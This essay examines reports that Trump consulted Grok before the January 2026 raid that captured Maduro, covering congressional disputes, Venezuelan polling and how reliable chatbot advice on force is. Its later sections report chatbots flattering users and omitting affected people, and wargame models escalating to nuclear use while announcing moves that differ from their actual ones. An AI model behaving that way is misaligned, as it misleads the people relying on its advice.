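Members of Congress had been trying for months to stop an attack on Venezuela with war powers resolutions, which direct a president to end military action that Congress has not authorised. The Senate rejected one in November by 51 votes to 49, with two Republicans voting for it, according to The Daily Signal. The Washington Times (2026) reported on the day of the raid that Democrats had filed another in December because they feared Trump was planning a military operation to change the Venezuelan government. Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia, who had forced the November vote, told his colleagues that the news was "a shock but not a surprise", according to the Congressional Record.

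The administration told Congress about the raid only after it was over. "We called members of Congress immediately after," Rubio said on 3 January. He said the raid depended on conditions that the military had to check each night, so officials couldn't call people and say it might happen "in the next 15 days." Trump added that Congress "has a tendency to leak". Yet he then told NBC that Congress had known about his administration's plans, and declined to give details, according to Axios' *Trump says U.S. stretch in Venezuela could last 18 months* (2026). Rubio's and Trump's accounts are compatible only if Trump meant that members knew in a general way that he was considering action, which had already been reported in the news.

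Rubio and other officials briefed congressional leaders behind closed doors on the evening of 5 January, the Associated Press reported. Donnelly wrote in *Classified Venezuela briefings precede likely war powers vote* that the leaders came out disagreeing about whether leaving Congress out of the decision was constitutional.

The administration's main answer was that the raid was law enforcement. Rubio called it "an arrest of two indicted fugitives of American justice", with the military supporting the Justice Department, and Caine called it an "apprehension mission". The House Republican Policy Committee's *Operation Absolute Resolve* makes the same case, starting from the March 2020 indictment. On this view, Trump didn't need permission from Congress, just as he wouldn't need it to have federal agents arrest a drug trafficker in Miami.

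This argument has some merit. Prosecutors did have an indictment, and law enforcement officers flew in with the soldiers and took Maduro into custody. But arrests don't usually involve more than 150 aircraft and the destruction of another country's air defences, and the United States also announced that it would run Venezuela. Trump himself didn't keep to the argument consistently. When a reporter mentioned that Rodríguez had called the operation a kidnapping, he replied, "It's all right. It's not a bad term."

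On 8 January the Senate voted 52–47 to take up a resolution against further military action. Six days later Rubio wrote to Senator Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. In a passage quoted by the Senate Republican Leader's office (2026), he said that there were no US armed forces in Venezuela and that any new operation that put them into hostilities would follow the Constitution. Two Republicans then changed sides, and the Senate blocked the resolution that day with Vice President JD Vance's tie-breaking vote. The House debated its own measure on 22 January (Congressional Record, 2026), and it failed in a 215–215 tie.

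The secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether Grok's answer affected the decision. A request to Congress in December would have left a record of what officials expected to happen in Venezuela, and anyone could now check whether their forecast changed after Trump talked to Grok.

### The reasons Trump gave

At the press conference on 3 January, Trump said Maduro had sent drugs, violent gangs and the inmates of Venezuela's prisons into the United States. He also said that Venezuela had stolen American oil assets and was hosting foreign adversaries, and he invoked the Monroe Doctrine, the old American policy of keeping rival powers out of the hemisphere. He spoke of Venezuelans' happiness mainly as something the United States would bring about, promising to make them "rich, independent, and safe" and saying that those living in America would be "extremely happy". He didn't mention AI or say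 that he had ordered the raid because he expected Venezuelans to welcome it.

Four days later David Sanger of the New York Times suggested to Trump that oil had made the difference. Trump denied it, listing drugs first and migrants second, and said, "The oil happened to be there." That denial is a bit hard to believe. Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters After Air Force One Arrival* (2025) records a reporter asking him on 17 December whether the blockade was meant to bring about regime change. He answered by talking about the oil that Venezuela had taken, and said "we want it back". By 9 January he was hosting oil executives at the White House. So his list of reasons is not a complete guide to his motives, and Grok's absence from it doesn't prove that Grok had no influence.

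Still, reporters gave Trump good chances to discuss how Venezuelans would react. On 3 January, one pointed out that the United States had sometimes ousted dictators without a plan for what came next, and asked whether that had weighed on his decision. If Trump had been relying on a forecast of cheering crowds, he might have mentioned it then. Instead, he said he had a "perfect track record" and listed earlier operations, including the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani and the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites. His confidence seems to have come from those operations.

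Sanger later asked Trump whether he had studied other occupations, such as those of Japan and Iraq, and what he had learned. Trump said he had learned "that it's highly risky" and began talking about Carter's failed raid. Sanger said he was asking about the occupations, but Trump went on to describe the sandstorm in Iran. Trump appears to have thought much harder about getting Maduro out than about what Venezuelans would do afterwards.

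AI came up several times in the same interview. Trump said America was leading in AI "because of me", predicted that AI would create jobs, and said he wasn't worried about people using it as a weapon. He didn't connect AI with Venezuela. When he described the reaction to the raid to NBC, he talked about his own supporters, saying "MAGA loves it."

Trump's silence about Grok is weak evidence that its answer didn't matter to him. Presidents rarely say whom they consulted before a military operation, and admitting that he had asked a chatbot would have been embarrassing while Congress was complaining that it hadn't been consulted. But Trump likes to boast about things that impress him, and he interrupted the Times interview to show the reporters his TikTok statistics. If Grok's answer had been important to him, he would probably have been tempted to mention it.

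### Four things the answer could have done

An adviser's answer can change a president's decision, confirm one he has already made, give him a justification to offer others, or just satisfy his curiosity. Each would leave different evidence.

The public record contains hardly any sign that Trump used Grok's answer to justify the decision. If he had, some trace should appear in what he told the public, Congress or his staff. His officials based their case on the indictment, and Trump talked mostly about drugs, migrants and oil. He could still have quoted Grok to a doubtful aide in private, and the aide might not have told anyone.

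Trump may have asked about Venezuela out of curiosity, as one of many questions that occurred to him during those hours with Grok. A transcript in which he asked once and then moved on to his place in history would support this. Follow-up questions about the Venezuelan army or Maduro's likely successor would look more like preparation. But even if he was only curious, he could have remembered the answer and been influenced by it.

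Showing that Grok changed the decision would require evidence that Trump opposed the raid or was undecided before the meeting, and favoured it afterwards. For example, an aide might remember him hesitating, or a planner might have received new instructions the next day. The timeline allows for such a change, since he seems to have approved the raid later in the month. But the known delays had other causes, such as the weather and operations elsewhere, and the talks with Maduro gave Trump another reason to wait. He also had a force in place, a tightening blockade and a secretary of state who had wanted Maduro gone for years. Tomazin's headline about Trump being talked into a war suggests he was reluctant, but nobody has reported that he was.

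Confirmation is more plausible. Trump was leaning towards the raid, and Grok's reported answer made it sound less risky politically. The evidence for this would be subtler, such as a witness who heard him repeat the answer when he approved the plan, or notes showing that he stopped asking what would happen to Venezuela after Maduro. Reassurance could have mattered even though the force was ready, because Trump still had to approve the plan, give the final order and decide whether to take a deal. The forecast of celebrations may have had the most effect on that last choice, if he rejected Maduro's offer after the December meeting, since a president who expects people to cheer has less reason to settle for oil and leave him in place.

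## Was Grok's answer right, and was it the right question?

Grok's reported answer was mostly right. Maduro was deeply unpopular, and many Venezuelans celebrated, although the street celebrations seem to have been mainly in other countries. But the answer was easy to get right, and Trump could learn almost nothing from it about whether Venezuela would be stable without Maduro.

### What people knew before the capture

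The best evidence about Maduro's popularity comes from the July 2024 presidential election. His government had banned the main opposition leader, María Corina Machado, from running, so Edmundo González, a former diplomat, stood instead. The electoral council, which sided with the government, declared Maduro the winner. Opposition observers then published more than 80 percent of the polling station tallies, which gave González 67 percent of the vote and Maduro 30 percent, according to *Venezuelans Welcome U.S. Intervention, But Hope for a Rapid Democratic Transition Post-Maduro*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Machado had a 72 percent approval rating in a March 2025 poll, according to *Fact-checking Donald Trump following U.S. attacks on Venezuela* (Jacobson and Ramirez Uribe, 2026).

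Maduro did have some support. Gallup's *Decade of Distress Clouds Venezuela's Future* puts his approval rating at 37 percent in June and July 2025, and 62 percent of Venezuelans told Gallup that their elections weren't honest. Some elected leaders have lower ratings, though people living under a repressive government may not tell an interviewer what they really think of it.

It was much less clear how Venezuelans would feel about the United States removing Maduro. Datanálisis, a Caracas pollster, found 55 percent against a foreign military attack and 23 percent in favour, as Common Dreams reported before the capture. AtlasIntel found that 34 percent of Venezuelans at home and 64 percent of those abroad supported a US intervention to topple him, according to Latin Times.

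The wording of the question mattered a lot. In an October 2025 survey of 1,103 people in Venezuela by the firm DC Consultores, only 17 percent thought Trump should intervene militarily inside the country, but 49 percent thought he should capture key members of the government, according to New Lines Magazine's *What Venezuelans Are Thinking Amid US Saber Rattling*. Capturing them would probably have required military intervention, so some people apparently supported the result without wanting to consider the method.

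Other forecasts and surveys disagreed. Hernández's *Most Venezuelans Consider a U.S. Military Action "Necessary and Legitimate"* (2025) described a qualitative study across fourteen states in which most participants, including some who leaned towards the government, saw foreign action as the only way left to remove Maduro. Such a study can show how people reason, but not how many agree. Truthout's *Experts Say Even Average Venezuelans Critical of Maduro Won't Back Regime Change* took the opposite view in its headline. In September 2025, Prensa Latina's *Venezuela responds with popular unity in face of US threats* cited a survey by a firm called Dataviva to claim that 77 percent of Venezuelans were willing to defend the country against the United States. Prensa Latina is the state news agency of Cuba, which was one of Maduro's closest allies.

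So informed people disagreed about how Venezuelans would take a US attack. Grok's reported answer avoided the disagreement by predicting that "many" Venezuelans would "likely" celebrate Maduro's "downfall", which leaves open whether most would and whether they would be happy about who had brought him down. The prediction was pretty safe, because even the 23 percent in the Datanálisis poll amounts to millions of people in a country of about 30 million, and roughly 8 million more have left since 2015.

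### Where people celebrated

TIME wrote that celebrations broke out in the streets after Trump ordered the mission. Bot Mutiny retold the passage without saying which country the streets were in. The House Judiciary Democrats, who cite TechCrunch's article, referred instead to "exiled Venezuelans in the United States". In Сизов's Ukrainian version of the story, the link for the celebrations leads to a New York Times report about Venezuelan exiles.

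The House letter is right about exiles but too narrow about where they were. A photograph in Caracas Chronicles' *Venezuelans' Bipolar Relationship with the US* (2026) shows Venezuelans celebrating in Lima, Peru, on the day of the capture.

Caracas, by contrast, was under "an anxious quiet" on 4 January, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026). The story described a mix of joy and trepidation, with dozens of shops, restaurants and churches closed. A photograph published with New Lines Magazine's *After Maduro's Capture, Venezuelans Now Live in Fear and Uncertainty* shows members of the *colectivos*, armed civilian groups loyal to the government, guarding the entrance to one neighbourhood on the day of the raid.

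People who are glad to see a president go may well stay indoors when his armed supporters are nearby, so the quiet in Caracas is poor evidence that people there were sorry. Still, reporters did not find the dancing crowds that TIME's phrase might suggest Trump imagined.

Trump may also have seen images of events that never happened. *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes* (2026) describes a flood of AI-generated images, recycled footage and videos of celebrations taken out of context. Trump and Musk were among the public figures who shared such misleading material. Nobody has shown that it shaped Trump's opinion of Grok, but someone who checks a forecast against social media can easily end up relying on fakes.

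Open politics returned slowly in Venezuela and carried some risk. On 10 February armed men in civilian clothes rearrested Juan Pablo Guanipa, an opposition leader who had just left prison, after he took part in a protest. The authorities later moved him to house arrest and then lifted it. On 12 February students rallied at the Central University for democracy and the release of political prisoners, while government workers held a pro-Maduro demonstration nearby and police kept the groups apart. CSIS noted that a new amnesty law excluded anyone who had promoted armed action against Venezuela by a foreign state. The exclusion could apply to Machado, and it gave ordinary people a reason to be careful about praising the raid in public.

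### What Venezuelans told pollsters afterwards

Polls are a better guide than street scenes to what people inside the country thought. At least four firms surveyed them in January. CBS News' *Survey shows strong support for U.S. role in Venezuela after Maduro's removal* covered a poll by Meganálisis, a Caracas firm, and Latin Times covered one that Premise conducted for The Economist. Gold Glove Consulting published its own report, *Los venezolanos mantienen la esperanza, pero desean una transición más rápida* (2026), as did AtlasIntel, *La intervención de EE.UU. en Venezuela* (2026).

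| Pollster | Dates in January 2026 | Sample and method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meganálisis | From the 6th | More than 1,000 people in several states | 92% grateful to Trump for removing Maduro |
| AtlasIntel | 5th to 11th | 1,539 people, recruited online | 51.6% wanted Machado to lead the country, 14% Rodríguez |
| Premise | 9th to 13th | 600 people, by mobile app | More than half approved of the operation, 13% opposed it |
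| Gold Glove Consulting | 24th to 30th | 1,000 people, face to face | 55% supported the capture, 34% did not |

The firms that reported 92 percent and 55 percent asked different questions, so the gap is less alarming than it looks. Someone can be grateful that Maduro is gone and still dislike how it happened. Gold Glove's figure is probably the most useful, because its interviewers met people in person, which avoids leaving out those without a smartphone, and because the firm compared how its respondents had voted in 2024 with independent counts of the election.

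Gold Glove also found the country badly split. Opponents of the government backed the capture by 86 percent to 7, while government supporters rejected it by 91 to 7. Independents, the largest group, backed it by only 50 to 35. Most respondents were uneasy about discussing politics with their neighbours, government supporters least so. If fear distorted the answers, it more likely hid support for the capture than inflated it.

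Support at home was well above the 23 or 34 percent that pollsters had found before the raid. Part of the change may come from the different questions, but some people probably changed their minds because the raid was over in a few hours and no occupation followed. When Gold Glove asked about deploying US troops, 48 percent were against it and 43 percent in favour. A forecast made in December depended on how the raid would go. If a helicopter had crashed into an apartment block, or the fighting had lasted for weeks, Maduro would have been just as unpopular, but people might have had far less to celebrate.

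Approval also came with reservations. Most respondents in the Meganálisis poll thought Trump cared more about oil than human rights, according to WLRN (2026). Latin Times reported that 72 percent in Gold Glove's poll said the country was going in the right direction, but 58 percent said security had got worse. A later Meganálisis poll suggested that Trump had lost some popularity in Venezuela by calling Rodríguez a "wonderful person", according to the Miami Herald.

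### What the answer left out

In the answer TIME reported, Grok did not mention any possible harm. The raid killed at least 47 members of the Venezuelan security forces and 32 Cuban military personnel, according to *Aftermath of US intervention*, a 2026 account by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). Months after the raid, the agency still described the total as unclear. In Catia La Mar, on the coast near Caracas, neighbours showed a photographer an apartment complex that they said US strikes had hit. A fuller answer to Trump's question would have included the Venezuelans who would be burying relatives as well as the many who would celebrate.

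The biggest omission was who would govern. Venezuelans lost a president whom most of them disliked and got his deputy, Rodríguez, whom 73 percent viewed unfavourably in Gold Glove's January poll. In the same poll, Machado's coalition led Rodríguez by 67 percent to 25 in a hypothetical election. A cheering crowd might have expected an election soon, and 68 percent of people wanted one within a year.

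They were still waiting in late 2026. Rodríguez worked closely with Washington, which restored diplomatic relations in March. That month she replaced the defence minister with Gustavo González López, a general who had once run an intelligence agency implicated in repression. Her interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, said in April that elections would come "when the time is right".

On 29 October Rodríguez promised elections under a new electoral authority but set no date, Martinez (2026) reported in *Venezuela Promises Vote but Names No Date*. Machado had by then returned to Venezuela, increasing the pressure on the government, according to La República's *El líder venezolano se compromete a celebrar elecciones mientras Machado ejerce presión* (2026). Estrategia & Negocios reported in *Delcy promete elecciones en Venezuela, pero evita fijar una fecha* (2026) that the United States was backing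 negotiations for a transition in 2027. So the transition Trump promised on the day of the capture might still happen, though probably somewhat later than most Venezuelans wanted.

Even with Maduro unpopular, a successful raid could have led to disaster if the army had split or the colectivos had started fighting the new government. CSIS judged in late February that the old order was ending without social upheaval, and there was no civil war by late 2026. Rodríguez avoided these outcomes partly by keeping most of the security apparatus. One interviewee told the EU agency in May that parties and civic groups were active again and more people were protesting, but that the means of repressing them remained intact.

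In a March poll by AtlasIntel and Bloomberg, 52.2 percent of respondents said civil liberties had expanded since the US intervention and 30.4 percent said they had shrunk. The improvement most respondents reported does not amount to the end of a dictatorship.

Foreign governments and lawyers objected for reasons that didn't depend on the mood in Venezuela. Chile's government condemned the US military action and called for a peaceful solution. Panel Ciudadano UDD (2026), a survey run by a Chilean university, presented Chileans and Venezuelans with the statement that the attack set a very dangerous precedent for countries' sovereignty "although some celebrate it today" (in Spanish). One can accept Grok's forecast completely and still oppose the raid. Maduro's case moved slowly. The court had not set a trial date by 4 June, and he was still fighting the charges in October.

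### How a true answer can be almost useless

Suppose that, before asking Grok, Trump thought Venezuela had a 60 percent chance of being stable after the capture. Suppose also that Grok had a 98 percent chance of predicting celebrations if Venezuela was going to be stable, and a 95 percent chance if it wasn't. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows what Trump believed or how often Grok would have given this answer.

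Now imagine 1,000 cases like this one:

- In 600 cases the aftermath is stable, and Grok predicts celebrations in 588 of them.
- In 400 cases the aftermath is unstable, and Grok predicts celebrations in 380 of them.

Trump hears the prediction in 968 cases, and the aftermath is stable in 588 of them (about 60.7 percent). Hearing it should therefore raise his estimate of the chance of stability by less than one percentage point, even though Grok's forecast of celebrations may be perfectly accurate.

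Grok's answer barely helps because Maduro was unpopular, and Trump would have heard so, whether the deputy was going to keep order or the army was going to break up. Iraqis cheered when Saddam Hussein's statue came down in Baghdad in April 2003, but correctly predicting the cheering would have taught someone very little about the years of war that followed.

Asking wasn't necessarily pointless. In the other 32 imaginary cases, Grok doesn't predict celebrations, and the aftermath is stable in only 12 of them. Trump's belief in stability should then fall from 60 percent to 37.5 percent. That answer would have been a serious warning, but he had only about a 3 percent chance of getting it.

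Trump could have done much better by asking whether the security forces would obey whoever replaced Maduro. Say a good adviser would answer yes in 80 percent of the cases that turn out stable and in 30 percent of those that don't (these numbers are also made up). A yes should then raise Trump's belief in a stable outcome from 60 percent to 80 percent, and a no should lower it to 30 percent, so either answer would help him decide. The CIA had studied roughly this question in the assessment that officials showed him.

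But Trump may not have been asking about stability. If he wanted to know how the capture would look on television, he asked a sensible question and got a good answer. Someone might also ask for a better reason, which is that they think Venezuelans should have a say in whether foreigners remove their president. They would want to know Venezuelans' opinion whatever it implied about the aftermath.

Even then, he would need to ask whether they wanted the United States to do it, not just whether they would be glad to see Maduro fall. In the polls available in December, support at home was below half, ranging from 17 percent for military intervention to 49 percent for capturing officials. Those figures would have been more useful to him than the word "many".

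Grok's answers may have included all this during the hours of conversation that TIME didn't describe, so the example applies only to the answer that TIME reported.

### Was Grok "ingenious"?

If Trump formed his reported opinion that Grok was ingenious because Venezuelans celebrated, he was judging it on a forecast that most informed people would also have got right.

Suppose Trump began with even odds that Grok was an exceptional forecaster rather than an ordinary one. If an exceptional forecaster would predict celebrations 98 percent of the time and an ordinary one 95 percent, a correct prediction should raise his estimate from 50 percent to about 50.8 percent. The 95 percent may be too high, since some commentators expected Venezuelans to reject regime change. But even if the figure were 80 percent, his estimate should rise only to about 55 percent.

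It would have been harder to predict that Caracas would be quiet while Lima celebrated, or that Rodríguez would denounce the raid and then work closely with the United States. Such predictions would have been impressive in December, but nobody has reported that Grok made them.

The best defence of the answer is that even an obvious forecast can help a president whose staff have told him the opposite. If Trump's aides had told him that Venezuelans would rise up against the Americans, Grok could have corrected a serious mistake. The aides would have had some grounds for that warning, because the Datanálisis poll showed most people against an attack and Maduro's government boasted of millions of militia volunteers.

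But none of the advisers whose views have become public seems to have given Trump such a warning. The CIA was reportedly concerned about the security forces, not the public. An aide may have warned him in private that the public could be hostile. If so, Grok's answer was more useful than the example suggests, but Trump would still have needed to ask the aide what the warning was based on, since "many would celebrate" and "many would fight" could both have been true.

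## How reliable is a chatbot's advice on using force?

By late 2026 the best AI systems could forecast many public events about as well as expert human forecasters, so a president had a decent reason to consult one. But Trump reportedly asked Grok in December 2025, when AI forecasts were worse, and his question was of a kind that AI systems found especially hard. Chatbots also tend to side with the user, and their advice on military force can change with the wording of the question.

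### Where an answer comes from

Most of what a chatbot can tell a president about Venezuela comes from the text it was trained on. How readily it disagrees with him depends a lot on a later stage of training, in which people or other AI models rate its answers and the company adjusts it to produce more answers like those that scored well.

The model writes an answer that fits the user's question, the earlier conversation, any standing instructions from the company, and the results of any web search. For example, if Trump had already told Grok that he wanted to be remembered for removing dictators, Grok would have been responding to that remark as well as to his question.

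Without a search, a chatbot has only its training text, which is usually months old. WIRED ran into this problem on 3 January, the morning of the capture. Shortly before 9 am Washington time, its reporters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the AI search service Perplexity, why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines had confused the user. Perplexity also denied that it happened, according to the extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. WIRED did not test Grok.

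A chatbot's ignorance of a raid that had ended only hours earlier is easier to excuse than its confidence, because it could have said that it hadn't looked for news. Slashdot's readers reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were all answering correctly by that afternoon, with links to the news. The strongest forecasting systems now routinely search for recent reports before giving a probability. Searching fixes the problem WIRED found if the system actually does it and reliable reports exist, but it can't uncover secrets, such as whether the raiding force was ready.

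Search can also introduce bias. Grok searches posts on X, which Maduro had ordered internet providers to block in Venezuela in August 2024. Venezuelans abroad could post freely, and in AtlasIntel's polling before the raid, they supported a US intervention at nearly twice the rate of those at home. An answer that relied on X might therefore have overstated Venezuelans' support for intervention.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. Suppose Trump asked, "How would Venezuelans react if we captured Maduro?" That question is about feelings, so a search would probably turn up the stolen election, Maduro's poor ratings and the millions who had fled. The natural answer is that many people would celebrate.

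Now suppose he asked, "What could go wrong if we captured Maduro?" The same chatbot would probably describe helicopters crashing in a city, armed loyalists on the streets, a split in the army, or a deputy keeping the old government in power. Someone who read only this answer might call off the raid.

Every sentence in both answers could be accurate, so fact-checking wouldn't reveal the problem. Each question draws out only some of the facts, and neither is about how likely any outcome is. A good analyst given the first question might answer it and then add that the army matters more than the crowds. A chatbot might too, but Trump shouldn't count on it.

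### Chatbots that take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often chatbots endorse what their users have done. The study tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, but not Grok. It first used 3,027 requests for personal advice that newspaper columnists or Reddit users had already answered. Among the answers that took a clear side, the humans endorsed the person's action 39 percent of the time, and the models did so 47 percent more. The text is unclear about whether this means 57 percent of the time or 86, but a chart caption suggests 86.

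The researchers then took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had said yes. On average, the models said the person was not at fault in 51 percent of them.

They also ran two experiments on 1,604 people in total to test how this agreement affects users. In the more realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that had been instructed to treat their behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable. People who got the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality and were more inclined to use it again. Both groups called their version "objective" or "fair" about equally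 often, so people who got the agreeable one apparently didn't notice that it was just agreeing with them.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect because the researchers had told the other chatbot to find the user in the wrong. A balanced chatbot would presumably have produced a smaller difference. The result may also not apply to a raid on Caracas, which is very different from a quarrel with a flatmate. TIME reported that Trump asked for a forecast, not for approval, so Grok apparently had no action to endorse.

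But a chatbot can approve of a plan without saying so. Cheng and colleagues note that when a user says what he thinks and asks what to do, a chatbot that only offers suggestions has accepted his view. They left such cases out of their main count. Someone who asks how people would react to a capture also takes the capture as given, and a direct answer doesn't challenge it. The researchers also found that the agreeable chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or that person's point of view. Grok's reported answer likewise didn't mention the people the raid might kill.

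Trump reportedly thought Grok was ingenious, which isn't much evidence that Grok was flattering him. His opinion fits the finding that people think highly of chatbots that agree with them, but it fits equally well with pleasure at a prediction that seemed to come true.

### Chatbots in simulated crises

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested chatbots on decisions closer to Trump's. The researchers wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and swapped different countries into them to produce 66,473 questions. They put these to seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but not Grok.

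One scenario is quite close to Venezuela's situation. A weaker state's reforms threaten the economic interests of a stronger one, whose companies and politicians want it to act. The stronger state can stay out, intervene covertly or intervene openly. The researchers included Venezuela and the United States among the country pairs in this scenario, but they left the analysis of particular pairs for later work, so there is no separate result for Venezuela.

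The models' advice depended on the options they were given. When a middle option was available, every model was less likely to recommend a high level of intervention, and generally less likely to recommend staying out. If an aide asked only whether to seize Maduro or leave him alone, a model that would have preferred sanctions might recommend seizing him.

The models' advice also depended on which country was asking. When the only choices were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smaller Llama model recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, Russia or India. An American president could therefore get more warlike advice than his Chinese counterpart from the same chatbot. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the training data may be the cause, though their study can't show that. They also stress that foreign policy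 questions often have no correct answer, so they measured the models' leanings rather than their mistakes.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and let each crisis unfold over many turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Grok was not included. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an action, and then chose its actual action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent accidents.

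At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule raised its choice to the maximum.

GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It was cautious in the open-ended games and lost all of them to the other models. In games with a deadline it won 75 percent, and its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to threatening a strategic strike. The deadlines came with different storylines, so Payne can't completely separate their effects. Still, the result is worrying for anyone who consults a chatbot in a hurry. In late December 2025, bad weather was delaying the raid on Caracas.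 An aide who asked a chatbot whether to go before the chance passed might have got a more aggressive answer than one who didn't mention the time pressure.

These games probably overstate how aggressive a chatbot would be as an adviser. The models were playing to win, some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, and the simulated leaders had nothing to lose. Payne didn't have people play the same games for comparison, but he cites a 2024 study of a US–China crisis in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Jensen and colleagues cite work finding that AI doesn't necessarily make a wargame escalate. Although these experiments don't establish that chatbots generally favor force, they show that a model that looks restrained in one test can recommend or choose force in another. That makes it hard to know in advance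 what advice a president will get.

### How well AI predicts events

The evidence on forecasting is more favourable to chatbots. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), averaged over many questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while saying 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

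xAI's models did fairly well around the time of the December meeting. ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. A preview of Grok 4.20 that ran in October 2025 scored 0.102, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. A leading model from a year earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 0.117. The superforecasters were still ahead of the best models by 0.017, which the institute described as about a year of progress. Nobody has said whether the Grok that Trump used was as good as the preview.

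In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, and combines the forecasts of several models. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that two entries from xAI were also too close to the superforecasters for the institute's test to distinguish them. The rules let companies add tools and extra information, so xAI's entries may have been quite different from the public version of Grok.

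The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises the further problem that the models may be copying prediction markets, where people bet on events. When the institute gave GPT-4.5 the market prices, the model's forecasts matched them almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.994. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in doubting their replacements, but the worry is reasonable. A president might not care where a correct forecast came from, but Grok would have had little to copy on how Venezuelans would feel about a secret raid, because few traders, if any, were betting on that.

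Another contest, run by the forecasting website Metaculus, avoids the problem of old human forecasts. A team of Metaculus's professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores over six contests. A score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

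| Contest | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps are close to zero. These results are for teams of bots, not for Grok or any other single chatbot, and the four best individual forecasters in the summer were still human. But the improvement since 2025 is large, and it has changed some minds. De Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are close, though he works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

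Unlike most of these questions, Trump's was what forecasters call a conditional question. He asked what would follow if he did something, rather than whether something would happen. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, around the time of the December meeting. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, and they were working on a better measurement.

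Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead someone who is deciding what to do. A made-up example has 100 possible versions of Venezuela. In 50 of them the army is weak, and the United States raids 40 of these, with a stable outcome in 32. In the other 50 the army is strong, and the United States raids only 10, with a stable outcome in 3. A forecaster asked how often things turn out well if there is a raid should say 70 percent, because 35 of the 50 raids end in stability.

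But Washington mostly attacked where the army was weak. If it raided all 100, with the same success rate against each kind of army, only 55 would be stable. A president who heard "70 percent" and didn't know which Venezuela he faced would be too optimistic by 15 points. He would do better to ask about a weak army and a strong army separately, and then ask his intelligence agencies which one Maduro had. Alexander describes a similar method, in which an AI system forecasts many combinations of circumstances. This would take people far too long, but it takes little computing.

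### The Chinese ship and the Iranian school

Raskin and Garcia used two military cases in the House letter to show that AI makes dangerous mistakes. In one, during the war with Iran in the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). Four sources told CNN that the military had made plans to intercept the ship, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). During the preparations, officials found that the chatbot had misidentified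 the cargo, according to the House Judiciary Democrats.

The mistake was ordinary for a chatbot, and a shipping expert could presumably have caught it. It became dangerous because the officers who made the plans received the chatbot's reading of a manifest as an intelligence report. Trump knew he was talking to Grok, but if he later told his staff he had heard that Venezuelans would celebrate, they might have taken it for an intelligence agency's view.

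In the other, much worse case, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. When Bloomberg investigated the strike, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, according to a summary by Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The AI was a targeting system that the military relied on for work that used to take human analysts hours.

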